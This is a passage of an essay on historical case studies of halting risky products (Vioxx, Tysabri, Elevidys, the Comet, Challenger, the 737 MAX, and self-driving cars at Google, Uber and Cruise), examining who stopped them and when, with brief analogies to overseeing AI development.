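But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials in *The Lancet* and concluded that the evidence available by the end of 2000 already showed that patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times the risk of heart attack. Their analysis was done in hindsight, and 24 of its 52 heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the argument about naproxen still partly applies. But it suggests that Merck should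 have treated the danger as likely.

The FDA took the warning seriously but moved slowly. Its advisers discussed the data in February 2001. That September, the agency wrote to Merck that the company's promotion of Vioxx played down the heart findings, and in April 2002 the findings were added to the label. Vioxx sales in 2003 were still about $2.5 billion, more than a tenth of Merck's revenue.

The trial that finally led Merck to withdraw Vioxx was designed to test whether the drug kept growths in the bowel from coming back. In the trial, called APPROVe, 2,586 people who had had such growths removed took Vioxx or a placebo. In September 2004 its safety board recommended stopping the trial because the drug was causing heart attacks and strokes. The published count of these and similar events was 46 among people taking Vioxx and 26 among those taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide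 on September 30, about a week after hearing from the board, and its shares fell 27 percent that day.

Once it had the APPROVe results, Merck did more than the regulator had asked. The FDA had not ordered a withdrawal, and in February 2005 its advisers even voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. But this was four and a half years after VIGOR, and the evidence had not become statistically stronger in the meantime. Here is the torcetrapib calculation for each set of results:

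| Trial and events | On the drug | Comparison | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUMINATE, deaths | 82 | 51 | 2.7 |
| VIGOR in November 1999, deaths and serious heart problems | 79 | 41 | 3.5 |
| VIGOR at the end, heart attacks | 20 | 4 | 3.3 |
| APPROVe, heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 46 | 26 | 2.4 |

The APPROVe figure rises to 2.7 after adjusting for the longer total follow-up in the placebo group. With or without that adjustment, both VIGOR results were further from what chance would produce than the results that led their makers to stop torcetrapib and Vioxx.

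Merck had a reasonable case for discounting VIGOR's heart attack results somewhat. A trial that tracks dozens of side effects will probably show a large gap in one of them by chance, and VIGOR was not designed to measure heart attacks. A more important reason was the comparison drug. The ILLUMINATE groups differed only in torcetrapib, and the APPROVe groups only in Vioxx, so extra deaths or heart attacks had one plausible cause. VIGOR compared Vioxx with another active drug, so Merck's scientists could argue in good faith that the other drug accounted for the difference.

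The committee could also have recommended ending VIGOR a few months early, but it had no authority over sales of Vioxx, which was already in pharmacies. After the trial, no independent body had both the job of finding out whether Vioxx raised heart risk and the power to stop sales in the meantime. Merck could have started a large placebo-controlled trial of heart risk in 2000, but it got its answer from a trial about bowel growths. An AI committee that oversaw only one training run would leave the same gap in oversight if customers and staff went on using the company's existing models.

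Merck eventually agreed to pay about $6.6 billion over Vioxx, not counting legal fees: $4.85 billion in 2007 to settle most of the injury claims, $950 million in 2011 to resolve US criminal and civil cases over its marketing, and $830 million in 2016 to investors. Vioxx brought in roughly $10 billion in the four years after VIGOR, so we can't be confident that the delay in withdrawing it hurt Merck financially. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from patient records and could be well off, but at the midpoint of their estimate, the injury settlement comes to about $43,000 per case.

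### Tysabri

Companies sometimes bring back a drug they stopped for safety reasons. Biogen Idec and its partner Elan won US approval for Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, in November 2004. On February 28, 2005, they suspended sales and all trials after learning that one patient had died of a rare brain infection called PML and that another probably had it. Biogen's shares fell more than 40 percent that day.

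PML is so rare in people with working immune systems that two cases among thousands of patients were enough to implicate a drug that acts on the immune system. A company can recognise this kind of harm without a control group, whereas two heart attacks among as many patients would be a weak statistical signal.

The companies then had specialists examine about 3,000 people who had taken Tysabri in trials. The specialists confirmed three cases in all and estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over a year and a half of treatment. The pause therefore gave patients a risk estimate to weigh against the drug's large benefit, since Tysabri had cut relapses by about two-thirds in a trial. FDA advisers supported the drug's return in March 2006, and the agency allowed it in June.

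Tysabri returned to the market on the condition that every doctor, pharmacy, infusion centre and patient using it enrolled in a monitoring scheme. Patients were generally not to take it with other drugs that affect the immune system, and doctors had to check them for signs of PML at set intervals.

None of this removed the danger. By January 2012 the FDA knew of 201 cases of PML among roughly 96,600 patients, a higher rate than the original estimate, partly because people had been taking the drug for longer. That month the agency approved a blood test that helps identify who is most at risk. If a halt must last until the company has fixed the fault, Tysabri's did not quite meet that standard. It seems more reasonable to say that the companies replaced an unknown risk with a known one and let patients decide whether to take it. They could do that because the people at risk were also the ones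 who stood to benefit.

### Elevidys

Pfizer, Merck and Biogen all stopped before a regulator forced them to, but in July 2025 Sarepta Therapeutics refused a regulator's request to stop Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Elevidys costs $3.2 million per patient and brought in about $820 million in 2024, nearly half of Sarepta's product sales. Sarepta was therefore almost a single-drug firm, and such firms tend to hold on to their only candidate.

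In June, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could no longer walk, after a second teenager in that group died of liver failure following treatment. It kept shipping the drug for boys who could still walk. It then emerged that a third patient had died, this one in a trial of a related Sarepta gene therapy for a different disease. On July 18 the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments voluntarily, and Sarepta refused. It argued that its data showed no new or changed danger for boys who could walk.

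Three days later, Sarepta gave in and agreed to pause shipments from the evening of July 22. It had no new safety data by then. The company said it needed a productive relationship with the FDA, which is a credible explanation because the agency decides whether Sarepta can sell its products in the United States.

On July 28 the FDA said that shipments could resume for boys who could walk, after concluding that the treatment had not caused the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil. In November it added its most prominent warning to the label and limited Elevidys to patients who can walk. This was close to the limit Sarepta had set in June. But Sarepta had asked to be trusted on that limit while half its sales were at stake, and the FDA could not have known in July that the company was right. The agency's review delayed treatment by about a week for boys with a disease that permanently destroys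 muscle.

The FDA never had to order the July halt. When Sarepta changed its mind, it knew the FDA could move to suspend the licence, although that process is slower and more formal.

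## Who stops an aircraft or a launch when the maker wants to continue?

Aviation regulators have a power much like the one Sarepta faced. An airliner can't carry passengers without a certificate of airworthiness, and the government that issued the certificate can withdraw it. But the regulator usually has to decide whether to do so before anyone knows why an aircraft crashed, and often while the maker insists the aircraft is safe.

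### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service when the British airline BOAC began flying it in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to withstand about 50 percent more pressure than usual.

On January 10, 1954, a Comet flying from Rome to London broke apart near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry* (1955), BOAC immediately suspended its Comet passenger services, though the government had not ordered this and left the aircraft's certificate in force.

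A committee then looked for the cause. Its members came from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which examined British aircraft for the government. Most of the wreckage was still at the bottom of the sea, so the committee listed everything that might have gone wrong, and engineers modified the Comets to guard against each possibility. For example, they put steel plate around the engine turbines in case a blade broke off, although no blade in that type of engine ever had.

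The committee thought a fire was the most likely cause. It also considered fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, but mainly in the wings. De Havilland had pressurised a test section of the cabin about 18,000 times before it cracked, which seemed to rule out fatigue in the cabin.

The Air Registration Board told the minister that "no definite reason for the accident has been established", but saw no reason to keep the Comet out of service once the modified aircraft had passed flight tests. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, also recommended a return to normal service because "everything humanly possible has been done". The minister agreed, and Comets resumed passenger flights on March 23.

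Sixteen days later, a second Comet crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. Like the first, it had taken off from Rome, and it had been flying for about as long and had reached about the same height. BOAC again stopped flying the Comet at once, and within days the government withdrew the certificate from the whole fleet.

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then tested a complete Comet cabin in a tank. They filled both with water and repeatedly pumped more into the cabin to simulate the pressure of each flight. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would only split, and investigators could see where the crack had begun.

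This Comet had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, the cabin split at the corner of a window, where the metal showed signs of fatigue. Stress at the window corners was much higher than de Havilland had realised.

| Cabin | Pressurised flights, or equivalent, before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | about 18,000 |
| Comet in the water tank | 3,060 |
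| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

De Havilland had expected a cabin to last about 10,000 flights, based on a misleading test of its own. The usual explanation is that the company had first pressurised the test section to as much as twice the working level, which stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The differences in lifespan among the other three cabins were less surprising, because structures built to the same drawings can differ at least ninefold in how many loads they survive.

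Wreckage from Elba confirmed that the cabin had failed through fatigue. Nobody could salvage the Naples aircraft, so the government told Parliament only that fatigue might have caused that crash too (Hansard, 1955).

The Comet's first halt was prompt, but it failed because officials let the aircraft fly again after a list of precautions, without an explanation of what had gone wrong. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* notes that the modifications covered only the areas where people believed the failure had begun. The long list omitted the real cause, which everyone had dismissed because of a reassuring test.

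Waiting longer to resume flights would probably have helped. The engines from the Elba wreck reached de Havilland's engine company on March 21, two days before flights resumed, and they showed no sign of having caused the crash. The front of the cabin reached investigators in mid-April. The tank test needed no wreckage, and investigators had it running less than two months after deciding to do it.

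In fairness to the minister, nobody in March expected the navy to recover as much of the aircraft as it did, so keeping the Comet grounded until someone found the cause might have meant grounding it forever. The second crash also pointed investigators towards the cabin, because it closely resembled the first and the modifications had made many other causes unlikely. Nobody suggested to the inquiry that anyone had knowingly taken an unnecessary risk.

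But the minister's advice was not fully independent. Of the Air Registration Board's 18 members, four represented aircraft makers, four represented airlines and four represented insurers. Its chairman also sat on the Air Safety Board. Both boards judged repairs that a committee including de Havilland had chosen.

The fault was not especially hard to fix. *"Slight" Changes Needed* (1954), a newspaper account of the inquiry, reports that Arnold Hall, the head of the investigation, testified that the Comet needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening. When his colleague P. B. Walker was asked how long the cabin of an existing Comet could safely last, he replied, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all" (*Comet Inquiry*, The Press, 1954). A redesigned Comet entered transatlantic service in October 1958, the same month as Boeing's larger 707, and de Havilland never regained its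 lead.

### The night before Challenger

The minister let the Comet fly again because nobody could point to a remaining fault. If he had required proof that it was safe, it would have stayed on the ground. The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 also depended on which of these two standards was applied, although this time the maker's own engineers wanted to stop.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, with rubber rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the 1986 Challenger accident, reconstructed a telephone conference between Thiokol and officials from NASA, the US space agency, on the evening of January 27. The overnight forecast was well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time, and recommended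 against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. After that launch, they had found the worst leakage past a seal.

NASA's booster managers objected strongly, arguing that the data were inconclusive because gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. One of them, George Hardy, was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but told the company he would not launch against its advice. So in practice, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by standing by its recommendation.

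Instead the company asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching without asking the engineers to vote.

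Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing its crew of seven. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval had not heard about Thiokol's original recommendation.

Before a launch, a contractor normally had to prove to NASA that its hardware was ready. Lund told the commission that this time Thiokol had tried to prove that the booster would not work, and couldn't. Boisjoly also testified that the burden of proof had been reversed. Nobody had ever launched a shuttle in such cold, so nobody could have proved either that the seals would fail or that they would hold. The decision therefore depended on which side had to supply the proof.

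The evidence linking cold to seal damage was stronger than it seemed that night, because the discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that seals were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

That makes 7 damaged flights out of 24. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the 4 coldest flights would all be among those 7 is 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 0.3 percent. This calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the cutoff was chosen after looking at the data. The pattern was still ample reason to wait for a warmer day, though it fell well short of proving that the booster would fail.

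The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. NASA was a poor outside check on Thiokol because, although it had the authority to stop the launch, it was also the party that most wanted to go ahead. The next shuttle did not fly until September 1988, after NASA and Thiokol had redesigned the joint.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, the A320neo. The MAX updated a 1960s design by adding larger engines, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly.

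On October 28, 2018, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving, and the aircraft landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out how the crew had regained control. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157.

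Boeing had seen signs of the danger years earlier. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance is based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

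In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. The chief project engineer who approved the change later told the committee's staff he hadn't known that MCAS used only one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if regulators required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the bill could have approached $400 million. Hours after approving a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing got permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to remove mentions of the system from the pilots' manual.

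In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's MAX factory, asked the company to stop production, writing that pressure to build faster was damaging quality. He later testified that when he told the head of the 737 program that the military would halt production in such circumstances, the program head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization". Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive after the Lion Air crash and then to its board, but production continued. Investigators traced the crashes to MCAS rather than poor work in the factory, so halting the line for the reasons Pierson gave might not have prevented them.

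After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA knew enough to consider grounding the MAX. Boeing told airlines how pilots should respond to a faulty sensor and began rewriting MCAS. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Because that estimate covered thousands of aircraft over several decades, a crash seemed unlikely in the few months Boeing needed to finish the fix, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying.

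After the second crash, other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. China grounded it on March 11, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on March 12. That day the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding, and Boeing's chief executive assured President Trump by telephone that the aircraft was safe. Canada grounded the MAX on March 13, and the FAA followed a few hours later, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents.

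The regulators that grounded the MAX first had no better technical information than the FAA. They considered two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months enough reason to ground it until someone explained them, while the FAA waited for evidence of a common fault. The FAA grounded the MAX only three days after the second crash, and no other MAX crashed in that time. Waiting for more evidence after the first crash had done far more harm, because the MAX kept flying and a second one crashed.

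The FAA's order stopped flights but not production. Boeing kept building the MAX at a reduced rate for nine months and parked about 400 aircraft that it couldn't deliver. It suspended production in January 2020, after the return to service was delayed again, and restarted in May, six months before the FAA let the MAX fly again. The grounding was for safety, but Boeing stopped production mainly to save cash and avoid parking more aircraft. In late January 2020, Boeing estimated the total cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion.

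The FAA cleared the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after 20 months. It required Boeing to change MCAS so that it compared both sensors, activated only once for each event, and could always be overpowered by the pilots. Boeing also had to separate some wiring and repair a warning that tells pilots when the sensors disagree. Airlines had to give pilots the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

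Boeing never came close to cancelling the program. It had orders for more than 4,000 aircraft and no other new airliner of that size to sell, and designing one would have taken most of a decade. Boeing could also fix the problem by rewriting MCAS, whereas Pfizer could not remove the harm from torcetrapib. An outside veto can keep a product out of use until the company repairs it, but if a repair is possible and customers are still waiting, the company has a strong reason to make the repair and seek approval again. The FAA approved the largest version of the aircraft on October 20, 2026, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Boeing (2026) announced that this version completed the MAX family and included an improved version of the sensor system.

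### Why delegation weakened the veto

The FAA could have withheld approval from the MAX in 2017 if it had understood MCAS. It did not understand the system partly because Boeing was responsible for much of the work of checking the aircraft.

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to judge whether designs meet the rules. Boeing paid the employees who did this, but they were supposed to act for the FAA. AI companies' internal reviewers are in a similar position, though they usually lack a regulator's backing.

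At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, another representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". After a test flight in 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Boeing colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

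The representatives had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of those who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Even without pressure, someone who has worked on a design for years may come to see its problems as colleagues do.

Delegation therefore left the FAA's legal authority intact but let Boeing control what information reached the officials who held it. The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual did not know that Boeing had just made it more powerful, and learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. A drug company cannot control what its data monitoring committee sees in this way.

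Delegating certification work to manufacturers also has advantages. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone the FAA could hire, and the agency would need far more staff to check everything itself. Airline travel also became much safer in the two decades before the 737 MAX crashes, while manufacturers did much of this work. An expert panel appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should stay.

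The committee's Democratic staff also wrote the House report with hindsight and about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing was not legally required to share the simulator result, and both the company and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. That seems right, because it is hard to defend a system that lets a company withhold a test result its own pilot called catastrophic.

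The FAA's limited access to Boeing's data was only part of the problem. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, and after Lion Air the agency kept the MAX flying despite its own estimate of further crashes. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in who could act as a representative. These changes should give the FAA more information, but it still has to be willing to act on it.

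### A limit on how many aircraft Boeing can build

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. US accident investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing, and blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers properly, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* (2026). They also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems in how it recorded the removal of parts.

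The FAA grounded the affected aircraft for inspection and let them return within weeks. Inspections could not correct how Boeing built new aircraft, so the agency also barred the company from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month. Boeing had planned to reach about 50.

To raise the limit, Boeing had to show that it could build aircraft faster without making more mistakes. This put the burden of proof on Boeing, as Thiokol's engineers would have expected. Boeing gave the FAA a quality plan and agreed to report six measures, including how many hours workers spent redoing work and how many jobs remained unfinished when an aircraft left the assembly line. FAA inspectors also reviewed the factory before each increase.

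The agency raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025. In May 2026, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company had passed the review for 47 a month. By September it was building at about that rate, but not steadily, because its factory in Renton, Washington, could not make wings fast enough. It delivered 41 of the aircraft in August.

Boeing wants to raise 737 MAX production to 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. To do so, it has to hold a steady 47 a month at Renton and start using a new assembly line in Everett. In November 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower) reported that the FAA had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete the last stages of an FAA audit before it could speed up production or deliver aircraft from the new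 line.

The FAA has returned some of the work it took from Boeing. After the MAX crashes, FAA inspectors took over the final check of each new MAX before delivery, and they later did the same for the larger 787. The agency began sharing this job with Boeing again in 2025, and in July 2026 it agreed to let Boeing issue the certificates for all new aircraft of both types (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The certificates cover whether each aircraft matches the approved design, which is a narrower question than whether a system such as MCAS is safe.

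A production limit has some advantages over a grounding. Boeing keeps earning money while it fixes its problems, so the FAA can keep the limit in place for years without threatening the company's survival or leaving airlines without aircraft. Compliance is also easy to check, because airliners are hard to hide and each one needs its own certificate. A limit on the pace of AI development would need something equally easy to count.

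The production rate is only a rough guide to safety, though. Boeing could build 38 aircraft a month badly or 52 well, so the limit would be of little use without the inspections and quality measures attached to it. A limit on output would not have fixed MCAS either, because every MAX had the same software no matter how slowly Boeing built it.

The limit has also restrained Boeing less than it might seem, because for much of the time the company could not have built many more aircraft even if the FAA had let it. Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for most of 2024, because of its own quality problems and then a strike of more than seven weeks, and it reached 38 only in the spring of 2025. In September 2026 a shortage of wings was holding it back. The limit did stop managers from planning a rapid increase before the factory was ready, which was the pressure Pierson had complained about in 2018.

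## Why did self-driving car programs stop?

Google, Uber and General Motors (GM) could put self-driving cars on public roads without a federal agency approving the software first, whereas the FAA can keep an airliner on the ground until it has approved the design. Arizona, where Uber did much of its testing, required little more than a person who could direct the car if necessary. So the companies mostly had to decide for themselves when to stop.

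Google dropped a driver-assistance product after filming its own staff using it. Uber stopped testing after one of its cars killed a woman. GM's subsidiary Cruise stopped after one of its cars dragged a woman and California suspended its permits. But Uber and GM later gave up their programs for financial reasons, and Ford and Apple gave up theirs without any serious accident.

### Google's inattentive commuters

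By the autumn of 2012, Google's cars could stay in a highway lane well enough that the company considered selling the feature. The car would steer and brake, and the driver would watch the road and take over if something went wrong. Google lent cars to employees from outside the project for the highway part of their commute. The employees promised in writing to pay attention at all times, and they knew a camera was filming them.

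The people testing Google's cars liked them and soon stopped watching the road. Google reported in 2015 that one man, travelling at 65 mph, turned round to look for his laptop in the back seat so he could charge his phone. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, renamed Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep. He said Google gave up the product within days of seeing someone nap.

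Improving the software would not necessarily have helped, because drivers stay alert when they have to correct the car every few minutes but have little reason to keep looking after a month without a correction. Google decided to build a car that needed no driver.

Google cancelled the product for safety reasons, and did so unusually early, acting on its own evidence before anyone was hurt. But it gave up very little, because it had not sold the product, advertising paid for the project, and the engineers went on to something more ambitious. It's also not obvious that the new plan was more cautious, since removing an inattentive driver also removes the only person in the car who might catch a mistake. It seems fairer to say that Google changed direction than that it halted its self-driving program.

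The story comes from Google, which had a commercial reason to tell it once rivals were selling driver assistance. But the danger was real. In April 2024, US safety regulators linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that Tesla began selling in 2015. Google kept its own product off the road, but other companies could still sell similar ones.

### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

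Uber's test cars also depended on someone watching the road. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

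The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was doing 44 mph. Even within the software's braking limit, the car could have stopped in less than half that distance. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

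The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had installed.

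That left it to the operator in the driver's seat to prevent the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

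Uber had evidence much like Google's. Each car had a camera facing the operator, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber treated the problem as individual misconduct, whereas Google had taken it as a sign that people can't do the job reliably. Uber checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. In autumn 2017 it also cut the number of people per car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

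The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, warned Uber executives and lawyers by email that the cars were often in accidents and that some operators were poorly trained. He recommended putting the second person back in the cars. The technology news site The Information made his email public that December.

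Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test a week later, when the company had already stopped. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it tested on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters with a maximum speed of 25 mph, compared with 45 mph at the time of the crash.

Uber had put two people in each car again, and a new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had removed the one-second delay and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. It had set up a separate safety department, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked in time. Companies' simulations of their own repairs deserve some scepticism, but this result is plausible because the original car had plenty of room to stop.

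The halt worked by the test used here if we count from Herzberg's death, because it held for nine months and Uber fixed the faults that had contributed to the crash. It came too late if we count from Miller's email or from the months when Uber was catching operators on their phones. The halt also cost Uber fairly little, because the test cars carried no passengers and earned nothing.

Uber gave up the program for other reasons. In May 2019, it told investigators that a full safety management system would take four to five years to build. In December 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand for rides, it agreed to hand the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invest $400 million in Aurora for a stake. Uber's program ended, but some of its people and technology moved to Aurora, which began running trucks without drivers in Texas in 2025.

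### What Cruise's car did

Cruise had gone further than Uber by running cars with nobody at the wheel. GM bought the company in 2016, and Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. By October 2023 it was asking California to let it expand its fleet there.

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked too late, ran her over and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching almost 8 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

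The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the cause, traced the second movement to an error about where the car had hit her. Just before impact, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly located her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. The car should have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person. Cruise had programmed it to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from detecting this.

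Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either. But an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

Cruise later estimated that a similar collision might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. If its cars drove half a million miles in the three weeks before they stopped, the chance of a repeat in that time would have been between 0.5 and 5 percent. That risk was a good reason to fix the software quickly, but it probably wouldn't have ended Cruise's business. The larger problem was what Cruise told regulators.

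### What the regulators saw

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with the government, and filed the firm's unusually detailed report with a California regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). According to the report, a Cruise engineer described the dragging in an internal message at 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash. Before 7 a.m., staff discussed it in two leadership meetings with a combined attendance of 109.

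Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports, which had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. That morning the company briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars. The staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, and to explain the dragging only if somebody asked. The presenter's internet connection was poor, nobody asked about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

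Weeks later, Cruise and the DMV still disagreed about how much of the video Cruise had shown. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage shown to the department ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's staff insisted that they had played all of it. Quinn Emanuel couldn't determine for certain which version they had shown, but thought they had at least tried to play the full one, and considered the company at fault either way.

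San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the same video that afternoon over a working connection. They asked about the second movement and had Cruise replay the footage up to half a dozen times, so anyone who saw the full video properly was likely to notice that movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13.

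The written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse, because a bad connection can't explain what was missing from them. Cruise left the dragging out of the reports it had to file one day and ten days after the crash, and included it only in the 30-day report. It had given a paralegal the main responsibility for preparing the reports.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the department's director that morning to try to prevent the suspension. Another executive set out to beg officials for one more day of discussions.

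The order applied only in California. Two days later Cruise paused driverless operations in every city, and it told NHTSA that the pause was "not related to any new on-road incidents" but would help rebuild public trust. In early November it recalled 950 vehicles, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the October collision.

Cruise therefore ran a driverless service for more than three weeks after its leaders knew about the dragging, and stopped only after a regulator acted. There is no sign that the fault hurt anyone else in the meantime. But the halt was late by the test used here, because Cruise had the evidence within hours.

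### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. It noted that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, which would be odd if Cruise were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

This finding warrants caution. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. The firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

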